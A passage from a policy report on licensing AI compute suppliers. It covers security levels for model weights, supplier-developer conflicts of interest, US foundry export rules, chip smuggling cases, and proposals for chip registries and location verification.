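| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

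The measures get much more intrusive at the higher levels. At level 3 an operator keeps the weights on a few closely watched systems, limits how many people can access them and runs a programme to detect disloyal staff. The top level requires isolated networks and hardware that the industry had not yet developed in 2024, and RAND thought developers would need the government's help to reach it. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what each level would cost a large data centre. The measures would also slow research, because engineers could not access the weights as easily.

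It is hard to say how many operators meet each level, because nobody publishes independent ratings. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the protections introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model were aimed at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most capable states. By the company's own account, that is roughly RAND's level 3. According to the private report described by TIME, AI data centres in general are vulnerable to Chinese espionage. The autumn 2026 break-ins at hosting firms suggest that some smaller operators are below level 3.

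A full licence should require level 3 from the start and level 4 by a published date. It should not require level 5, because no supplier would qualify. CMMC level 2 or its equivalent would suit most limited-licence suppliers, such as landlords who hold site plans, but a chip designer whose firmware runs in every cluster might need something closer to CMMC level 3. The 15 basic requirements of CMMC level 1 and a signed self-assessment should be enough for registration.

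Tiers work least well for the security test, because a thief gains as much from a small operator's copy of the weights as from a copy in a gigawatt data centre. The regulator should therefore apply RAND's security levels to every operator that holds a frontier model's weights, whatever its tier.

### Independence from the developer

A regulator will often depend on a supplier to tell it how much compute a developer used and for whom. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that providers and developers could have strong incentives to collude on false reports. The two might report a large training run as several small ones, for example, or agree not to mention a security breach. The links between them are now very large:

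| Supplier | Developer | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind | Same company, which also designs its own TPU chips |
| Google | Anthropic | A stake of about 14% in early 2025, without voting rights; a deal in October 2025 for up to a million TPUs |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion of investment agreed by the end of 2024 |
| Amazon | OpenAI | An investment of up to $50 billion, announced in February 2026 |
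| Microsoft | OpenAI | A stake of about 27% after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025; OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | An investment of $30 billion, announced in February 2026 |
| AMD | OpenAI | OpenAI may acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, as it buys AMD's chips |
| xAI | Anthropic | A competitor that rents it a data centre |

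Microsoft valued its stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025. A full year of the maximum daily fines in Senate bill S.5616 would have cost it less than 0.3% of that, so the fines would give it little extra reason to tell the truth. Microsoft might still tell the truth without them, and a public company that lied would also risk lawsuits and prosecutions.

Amazon has invested in two competing developers, so it has less reason than an investor in only one to help either gain an unfair lead, but it may learn the secrets of both. xAI is both Anthropic's landlord and its competitor. It is unlikely to cover up Anthropic's violations, so its reports might be unusually trustworthy, but it also has more to gain than any other landlord from spying on a run or interrupting it. A regulator that cared only about collusion would welcome this arrangement, but if it also cared about sabotage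 or theft, it would want strict limits on what xAI's staff could access.

Shareholdings are only part of the problem. CoreWeave had a strong reason to please Microsoft in 2024, whoever owned its shares, because Microsoft provided most of its revenue. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had with OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services, and that some investors had rights to information or consultation beyond those of an ordinary shareholder.

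A full-licence applicant should disclose every financial link with a developer: shares, options, loans, guarantees, board seats, minimum spending commitments and the share of its revenue that each developer provides. The regulator could check much of this against the developer's accounts and the contracts. A limited-licence applicant would report any stake above 5% that it holds in a developer or that a developer holds in it, and any developer that provides more than a quarter of its revenue. A registered firm would only have to say whether it belongs to the same corporate group as a developer.

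The regulator should use the independence test to decide how much to rely on the supplier's own reports, rather than treat it as pass-or-fail like the other five. If it were pass-or-fail, Google could not get a licence for its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon might not get one either. The regulator could accept an independent provider's reports with occasional checks, while a provider that belongs to the developer would need someone else to confirm the important figures.

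### Auditors, reporting lines and divestment

Outside auditors are the most practical answer, but they can verify some facts much more easily than others. Hardware leaves evidence that neither the operator nor the developer fully controls. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 16,000 H100s can draw around 20 megawatts before cooling. If the operator claimed the cluster was idle, an auditor could check the power company's meter readings. An auditor could also compare chip purchases with the machines on the floor. Auditors would find it much harder to establish what a busy cluster was doing, because the logs belong to the operator and the code belongs to the developer.

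The auditor should also be independent of the supplier. The data-centre checklist required an accredited assessor, which protects against incompetence but not against an assessor that wants to keep its client. EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing. For full-licence suppliers, the regulator should choose the auditor, replace it every few years and recover the cost through fees.

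A cheaper option is separate reporting lines, in which the staff who measure compute and report to the regulator would answer to a board committee instead of to the managers who sell capacity or train models. This protects an honest employee from pressure by a sales manager, but it helps much less when top management wants the false report. In an integrated company, the managers who sell capacity and those who train models eventually answer to the same person. Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind, for example, both report to Alphabet's chief executive. Separate lines would be most useful if the head of compliance also had a legal duty to report violations directly to the regulator, and protection from dismissal for doing so.

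Divestment would force a supplier to sell its stake in a developer, or a developer to sell its data centres. This would remove the financial motive, which auditors can only watch for. But it would do nothing about a supplier that depends on one customer for most of its revenue. It could also make a developer's weights easier to steal, because a developer without its own data centres would have to let another company's staff administer the machines that hold them. A forced sale of this size would also affect competition, take years and probably end up in court.

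European electricity law offers a compromise. Since 2009, EU countries have been able to make energy groups sell their transmission networks, or let them keep ownership while an independent operator runs the network. An AI regulator could similarly let Google keep its data centres but have an independent firm run the power meters, the chip inventory and the usage logs. That firm would not need access to model weights. It would still depend on the cooperation of Google, which would design the systems that produce the logs, but more people would have to take part in a false report.

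The regulator should start by requiring disclosure and choosing the auditors itself. It should also require separate reporting lines for any full-licence supplier with a large stake in a developer. Having an independent operator run the meters and logs makes most sense where the supplier and developer are the same company. The regulator should reserve divestment for a supplier that has already filed false reports to protect a developer it partly owns.

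### The six tests by tier

The requirements below are part of the illustrative scheme. An operator that holds a frontier model's unpublished weights must meet the full-licence security standard even if it needs only a limited licence.

| Test | Full licence | Limited licence | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and foreign control | All owners above 5%; any stake linked to a restricted government; lenders who could take control | Owners above 10% | Owners above 25%, checked against sanctions lists |
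| Integrity | Police and background checks on directors, managers, large owners and everyone with administrator rights or unescorted access | Checks on directors and large owners, and on staff who can reach frontier weights; firm vets other technicians | Signed declaration |
| Technical competence | Live demonstration, three-year incident record, named head of security | Outside certificate and one practical exercise | None |
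| Financial soundness | Three years of audited accounts, large customers, insolvency plan, cash for 90 days | Accounts and insolvency plan | Duty to report insolvency |
| Physical and cyber security | RAND level 3 at once and level 4 by a published date, with a yearly outside assessment | CMMC level 2 or equivalent; closer to level 3 for some chip designers | CMMC level 1 or equivalent, self-assessed |
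| Independence | All financial links with developers; auditor chosen by the regulator; separate reporting lines where a stake is large | Stakes above 5%; developers that provide over a quarter of revenue | Statement of whether it shares a corporate group with a developer |

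## Chip designers, fabs and packagers

US export controls sort some chip makers by how far the government trusts them. BIS set up the system in January 2025, in a rule on due diligence at foundries (fabs that make chips to other firms' designs), and tightened it in the November 2026 remote-access rule. The system determines which chips can leave a fab without an export licence. It is the closest existing model for tiers in this part of the supply chain, although it doesn't license anyone to trade.

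These rules bind a fab in Taiwan because the United States also claims control over foreign goods made with American software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that this can include a product that has no American parts and never enters the United States. Advanced fabs depend on American tools, so BIS can control almost everything they make.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

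Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, when US restrictions took full effect. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a logic die that TSMC had made. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the Huawei part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the figure at almost three million. An Ascend 910B does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so two million of them would equal roughly 650,000 H100s. The true equivalent is probably lower, since some dies would have been faulty or damaged in packaging.

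In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies from China and Singapore to its export blacklist. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. No penalty seems to have been announced since.

When BIS explained the foundry rule in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), it described the same kind of scheme as in the Huawei case, though it did not mention that case. A customer orders a die, understates the die's performance and has another company package it into a more powerful product. BIS had previously told fabs to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. Fabs could not easily check a chip's performance themselves,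 because some contracts barred them from analysing the customer's design file, which might not reveal the performance anyway.

### The presumption

Under the January 2025 rule, BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip a fab or packager wants to export is an AI chip for data centres. "Advanced" means that the fab used a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or transistors that are not flat. Most modern phone and laptop processors meet that description too. The fab must treat the chip as controlled unless one of these conditions rebuts the presumption:

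- The designer is "approved" (on a list of firms that the US government has vetted) or "authorized" (based in a suitable country and willing to let the fab report on it).
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit.
- A packager on a second approved list attests to the same thing.

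BIS accepts a trusted designer's figures for a chip's performance, but a powerful chip remains controlled. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its H100 still counts as an AI chip because its TPP is about 16,000, above the main limit of 4,800.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. The fab estimates the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million, so a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 22.5 billion. Two such dies in one package would exceed the limit at 45 billion, so BIS wants the count from whoever does the packaging.

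Until 2027, a product must have fewer than 30 billion transistors to pass, with or without HBM. That limit will stay the same for products with HBM. For products without it, the limit will rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS gives no figure for 2028 in its explanation.

Transistor count is only a rough guide to whether a chip is useful for AI. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than an H100. This causes Apple little trouble because it is an approved designer, but a small company with an equally large chip might need a licence. BIS chose transistor count as the test because a fab and a packager can verify it together without relying on the customer.

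### Approved and authorized firms

The first approved list of designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. It also included Boeing and the payments company Block, which designs chips for mining bitcoin. The list of packagers had 24 names, among them TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE. Officials chose these firms after checking public and government information, so none had to apply. Fabs have no approved list of their own, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

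A firm that wants to join either list sends BIS a request with details of its identity, ownership and record-keeping. The End-User Review Committee, the group of government departments that was also to vet foreign data centres, then decides. It considers the firm's compliance with export controls, its past uses of chips, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion, and the quality of export controls in its home country. It may also want to inspect the site. Under the committee's existing rules, approval must be unanimous, but a majority can remove a firm.

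Firms based in an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there, cannot be approved. BIS fears that their governments would press them to give fabs false information. Other applicants that are refused can still seek ordinary export licences or apply again.

The committee's factors cover much of what a licensing regulator would want to know about a firm's ownership and integrity, but not its finances or its independence from AI developers. BIS does not seem to have published how many firms the committee has refused, so it is hard to tell how demanding the process is.

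Authorized status is easier to get. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies. It must not be located in an arms-embargoed country or have an ultimate parent there. It must also give its fab the information BIS requires. There is no list of authorized designers, as ArentFox Schiff explains, so the fab has to judge whether a customer qualifies.

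### What fabs report

A fab that makes controlled or presumed AI chips for an authorized designer must report to BIS within about a month of the end of each quarter. The report lists the designer's name, address and contact details, the names of the products, their model numbers if known, and how many the fab sold.

The fab must also complete a vetting form on whether the designer is a genuine business and whether any party to the sale is on a US blacklist. Warning signs also include a customer that seems to be paying too much or a freight company named as the final destination. The fab must investigate any warning sign before going ahead.

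Fabs do not have to file these reports on approved designers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all approved, so the reports leave out the designers of most of the chips that frontier developers use. This exemption makes sense for BIS, which wants to catch unfamiliar customers that are concealing something. But it would leave a large gap in the data for a regulator that wanted to know how much AI computing capacity was being made.

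### The moved deadline

Authorized status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. After that date, only designers that had applied for approval would keep it, and only for 180 days from their application. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which took effect six days before the deadline, moved it to 31 December 2026. BIS said that firms needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process their applications. It expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for advisory opinions and 20 more approved designers, but these were paperwork estimates, not a forecast of how many applicants would succeed.

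A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 will have until about 29 June 2027 to win approval. But if the 180 days still run from the date of application, a firm that applied before July 2026 and has had no answer will lose its authorized status at the end of the year.

### The November 2026 changes

The remote-access rule closed both attestation routes to many designers. According to National Law Review, the change applies only where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of three BIS country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia) or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This fits the summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which limits the change to designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026)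 describes the change as if it applied to designers everywhere.

The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains the evasion BIS wanted to stop. A Chinese investor could set up a company in South-East Asia, keep each chip's transistor count under the limit and have a Korean or Taiwanese fab make it. According to 이, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestation routes. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, and they may now lose some of that business.

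The rule also introduced a requirement for fabs and packagers to get a licence to export an advanced chip to any country if it counts as an AI chip and its designer is neither approved nor authorized. The January 2025 rule had relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. So before November 2026, a presumed AI chip bound for Japan, for example, probably needed no licence in practice.

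This matters a great deal to designers based outside Taiwan and the two allied groups, who could not be authorized under the January 2025 rule either but now need a licence to send their larger chips to any destination. Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Nvidia's and Intel's Israeli teams should be safe because both parent companies are approved, so the burden will mostly fall on start-ups. It is less clear whether an Israeli designer can still use a packager's count for a small chip, because Israel is in group D:4 but BIS exempts it from the AI chip licence requirement that applies to most of that group.

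### One chip under both rules

Suppose a Singapore start-up with local owners designs a processor for warehouse robots. The processor has one 250-square-millimetre die and no HBM. TSMC makes the die on its 7-nanometre process, and ASE, an approved packager, packages it.

Under the January 2025 rule, BIS presumes that the start-up's chip is an AI chip because of the process used to make it. The start-up can't overcome that presumption through its own status, because it is neither an approved designer nor in a country whose designers can be authorized. But ASE can overcome it by attesting that the package has about 22.5 billion transistors, which is below the limit.

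Under the November 2026 rule, ASE's count no longer helps because the designer is in Singapore. TSMC and ASE must treat the robot processor as an AI chip and get a licence to ship it anywhere, unless the start-up gets approval first. The table shows how the result changes if another company designs the same chip.

| Designer | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Passes, as an approved designer | Passes |
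| Japanese start-up | Passes, as an authorized designer or on ASE's count | Passes, at least on ASE's count |
| Singapore start-up with local owners | Passes on ASE's count | Needs approval or a licence |
| Singapore start-up with a Chinese parent | Passes on ASE's count | Needs a licence and cannot be approved |

The change may also affect chips unrelated to data centres. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has 19 billion transistors. TSMC now seems to need a licence to export it because its designer is Chinese and cannot be approved. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS will consider some less powerful chips for China case by case, but by default it will refuse most other applications involving arms-embargoed countries.

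Sophgo's order would probably have needed a licence even under the January 2025 rule. Because Sophgo was Chinese, it could not be approved or authorized, and it could have avoided the presumption only if TSMC or an approved packager had confirmed that the finished product was small. The November changes address smaller chips, for which there is much less public evidence of harm. BIS may have better evidence than it has published, but the burden on honest designers in Singapore or Brazil is already clear.

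### What a licence could ask of a fab

A domestic regulator could copy the customer checks almost unchanged. Fabs have few customers for their most advanced processes and work with each for months before production starts, so checking who owns a designer should add little cost. The regulator could also require every contract to let the fab analyse the design file for this purpose. That would remove one of the obstacles BIS identified, though the fab might still misjudge what it found.

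Counting output would be more useful, if it covered the big designers too. A fab knows how many wafers it has made of each design. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's, so the 16,000 chips that would put a data centre in the illustrative scheme's top tier need only about 270 wafers, before allowing for faulty dies. TSMC had capacity for about 17 million wafers in 2024 across all generations. An order big enough to equip a frontier training site is a tiny part of a large fab's work, so the regulator would have to set a low reporting threshold to catch it. The regulator should also add up each designer's orders over a year, so that designers couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting them.

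BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a precedent for making sellers account for fab output. A company that wants to sell certain AI chips to China must certify that making them will not take foundry capacity from American customers. The policy also caps sales to China at half the volume the company ships within the United States.

The regulator could then compare the fab's figures with the packager's. If a fab shipped 100,000 large dies and approved packagers received only 60,000, somebody would have to account for the other 40,000. This comparison might have exposed the diversion to Huawei much earlier. Faulty dies and stockpiles would cause innocent gaps, so the regulator would have to look for large ones that lasted. The check would be weaker when TSMC both made and packaged the chips, because both figures would come from the same company.

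Fabs can stay in the registration tier of the illustrative scheme, with reporting duties added. The US system partly supports this, since it vets designers and packagers but not fabs. It is also a reason to move some packagers to a higher tier. If the regulator relies on a packager's count to decide whether a chip is controlled, it should investigate that packager as it would an applicant for a limited licence, because the packager's customer is often the designer that wants a low count.

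A domestic licence would reach far fewer fabs than US export controls do. An American regulator could license TSMC's plant in Arizona but not the ones in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. Britain has no fab that makes leading AI chips, so a British regulator could only put conditions on imported chips.

### What a fab cannot know

A fab finishes its work months before anyone uses the chip, so it could not meet a licence condition requiring it to prevent misuse. A cautious fab might respond by refusing small customers.

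Customer checks also cover only the fab's direct customer. A fab can establish that a designer exists, has engineers and is not on a blacklist. If the designer is a real company that secretly works for someone else, as TSMC's dealings with Sophgo suggest can happen, the fab may find nothing wrong. Finding out where chips go after the designer sells them is a job for sellers and resellers.

### Memory and equipment makers

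The United States began to control HBM in December 2024, through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Until then, its controls on AI hardware had focused on processors. The new controls can apply to memory from SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron, because the Korean firms also use American technology.

A memory maker knows even less than a fab about how its product will be used, but its sales figures would be a good check on those of other suppliers. For example, an H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a designer that bought 500,000 stacks for H100s could make at most 100,000 of them. Memory makers would only need to register and file a quarterly sales return. Only three companies make HBM, so the regulator would have few reports to read.

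The same December 2024 rules tightened controls on chip-making equipment. BIS added 140 entities to its blacklist and gave 16 companies a special designation that blocks a wide range of foreign-made tools, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. Mondaq says the rules cover virtually every chip-making machine in the world, since BIS presumes that each contains at least one American chip. BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with their own controls, so the rules are narrower in practice. ASML needs Dutch permission to sell its most advanced machines to China and has never received it for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

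A domestic licence would add little. ASML sold 44 extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2024. Each is too big to move unnoticed and depends on ASML's engineers for maintenance. A regulator could ask once a year for a short list of their locations.

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to align their equipment controls with American ones. It does not seem to have become law by the end of November 2026. An amendment on chip-technology controls filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called such controls a bipartisan priority, so the idea may well survive even if the bill lapses in January. The bill would restrict where equipment makers can sell, but it would not test whether they are fit to supply frontier AI.

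## Chip sellers, server makers and resellers

Regulators can find AI chips fairly easily in the factory and in a large data centre, but tracking them between the two is much harder. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally an operator, and each firm usually knows only its own customer. The hardware is also easy to move, since an eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van.

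On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the leak was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Nvidia had long maintained that its most advanced chips were not reaching China this way.

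### Estimates and court cases

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000. The range is wide because the center had to rely largely on press reports and other public evidence of smuggling.

Prosecutions give smaller but firmer figures. In October 2025 a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. The Justice Department alleged that others in the same network used American front buyers and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, allegedly using a company that had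 "Realtor" in its name but had never sold any property.

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group displayed dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If this is true, inspectors who only count machines and read their labels can be fooled.

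Some evidence comes from routine business filings. Freedom Bunker's *Mapping Alleged Chinese Spy Network Behind Banned Nvidia Chip Flows To China* (2026), which repeats Bloomberg's reporting, describes a January 2025 filing in which a Shanghai company pledged 193 servers, worth about $73 million, as security for financing. Bloomberg traced 22 of them, Dell machines with restricted Nvidia chips, to a purchase by the Singapore firm Aperia. The filing did not show how the chips had reached Shanghai. Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 over diversion concerns, and Singapore charged Aperia's chief executive with defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

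### Megaspeed

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. It grew out of a Chinese gaming company, and US authorities have been investigating it since 2024, according to Barik, in *Jensen Huang Row*. Much of what the public knows comes from press reports, which *AI and spies* (2026) and International Business Times UK's *Suspected Chinese Spy Allegedly Used Affair With NVIDIA's Jensen Huang* summarise. The main claims stood as follows on 4 December 2026:

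| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years | The Information | Press report |
| It steered Nvidia chips to China | Unnamed sources in The New York Times | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing; the Justice Department is investigating |
| A former Megaspeed executive helped Chinese firms get about 240,000 chips, worth $7.5 billion, through distributors | The Information | Reuters could not verify it |
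| Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections | Huang's testimony | Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 |

No court or agency seems to have found that Megaspeed broke the law. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. He did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted the chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). His opinion should carry little weight, since Nvidia made the sales and he has acknowledged an affair with the former executive, which he did not report to Nvidia's board or to the government. Evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers would also prove little, because renting them chips in a third country was not necessarily illegal.

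The case suggests two licence conditions, even if Megaspeed is innocent. Senior managers at a chip seller should disclose personal and financial ties to large customers, and a seller that cuts off a customer over suspected diversion should have to tell the regulator. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not speak publicly about its concerns until the hearing almost 18 months later, so other sellers may not have known about them.

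### A registry of chips

A chip registry would work much like a car registry. The designer would register each chip at its first sale, the seller and buyer would both confirm every later transfer, and the last owner would report scrapping it. If a server turned up in Shanghai, investigators could look up the last registered owner of its chips. The registry should identify chips by a code stored in the hardware, because smugglers can easily swap labels.

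The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would allow something similar for exports. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported AI chip's location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chip.

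None of these requirements would apply to chips inside the United States. This is a serious gap, because the network in the Texas case allegedly bought its chips from American sellers through front companies. A chip sold domestically would be recorded only when someone declared its export, and a smuggler would not declare it. A domestic licensing scheme could fill the gap by requiring sellers to register chips at the first sale.

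Registration should cost the seller little. The servers in the Shanghai filing were worth about $380,000 each on average, so a fee of $100 per server would add less than 0.03% to the price. A stronger objection is that a full registry would show competitors who was buying how many chips, and would give a hacker who copied it a list of targets and their locations. The regulator could reduce the damage by storing owners' names separately from locations and giving sellers access only to their own entries.

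### Location verification

A registry records where an owner claims a chip is. To test the claim, a trusted server at a known location can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of cable between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if part of the link used radio, which is faster. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

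A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because congestion can make a chip in the next building seem far away. The regulator should therefore repeat the test before treating a slow reply as a warning sign. The test is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is under 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side, and the chip's own processing time counts towards that limit.

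Measuring a chip's distance from a trusted server cannot show who owns the chip or who is using it over the internet. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if all its users were in Shanghai. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also defeat the test by having a small computer near the server respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, but when it failed to respond, the regulator would at least know where to send an inspector.

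Industry has objected that the technology isn't ready. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association calling the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since weakened that argument. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits. Tracking is evidently feasible for customers who cooperate, but there is much less evidence on how well it would work against customers who try to defeat it.

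The former congressman also fears that new restrictions would drive buyers to Chinese chips. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. These figures are weak evidence that location checks would drive buyers away, because US rules already restrict American sellers more in China than in any other market. A buyer in Indonesia might not mind a signal that reveals its location to within a few hundred kilometres.

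A foreign buyer has more reason to worry that someone could switch its chips off remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a "kill switch". To reassure buyers, Huizenga's text provides that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (software that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. But it doesn't forbid a company to add its own kill switch. A licence condition could forbid this and also let independent engineers inspect the code.

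### Customer checks and reports of missing chips

Sellers under US export rules must identify the buyer and, since November 2026, also warn recipients that renting large amounts of compute to certain foreign companies may need permission later. BIS now also expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, according to National Law Review. For a domestic licence, the regulator could add a visit to the delivery address of any large order. Such a visit might have raised doubts about the supposed estate agent in Florida.

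Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department could also require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of a prohibited country, or someone tampered with the mechanism. Owners would first get a reasonable time to check or repair it, which matters because a network fault can initially look much like a theft. The regulator should also hear from the customer before it warns other sellers, since a mistaken report could ruin an honest firm.

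### The two bills in Congress

By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act were close to becoming law as parts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed gave it on 3 December, and that the two acts had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for over half a century.

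The Chip Security Act gives Commerce considerable discretion. Within a year of enactment, it would have to require a security mechanism for every AI data-centre chip that anyone exports or transfers abroad. In Huizenga's text this could be:

- timed location checks
- periodic audits or stock counts on site
- periodic declarations by a trusted firm, such as an American company that keeps control of the chips
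- another method that Commerce considers reliable

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers. It could also waive them, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules were widely available.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler can prepare for a periodic audit by moving machines in or out. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers supports the point. Commerce could address this problem by making audits random, which the bill's wording allows.

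The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would require a licence for each export of AI chips to a company from China or one of a few other countries. BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that the buyer would not help its country's armed forces or intelligence services. The bill would also cancel existing licences and bar all new ones until the administration had sent Congress an AI strategy. In the House version, Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Eastland describes the latest version as a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200.

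### Conditions on H200 sales to China

BIS has already tried attaching detailed conditions to a seller. Until January 2026 it normally refused applications to export the H200 to China. It then agreed to consider each application for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed, if the seller met several conditions. Besides the condition on foundry capacity and the cap on sales to China, BIS requires the following:

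- An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.
- The seller must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking remote users, and list any remote users from China and seven other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must verify that it will not pass models trained on them to anyone BIS doesn't know about.

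The cap and the laboratory test are good models for a supplier licence. The cap covers all sales since the chip's launch, so a designer that had shipped a million H200s to US customers could send at most 500,000 to China. BIS could check the figure against the company's sales records. The laboratory can measure a chip without relying on the seller's or buyer's word.

The conditions about the buyer are much weaker. Nvidia can obtain a description of a Chinese data centre's customer checks, but it would struggle to find out whether staff follow them. BIS reserves the right to confirm what sellers certify, though its officials would need China's cooperation to visit the data centre. Little more evidence may emerge on how the conditions work, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and the AI OVERWATCH Act would cancel its licences.

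### The five-country requirement

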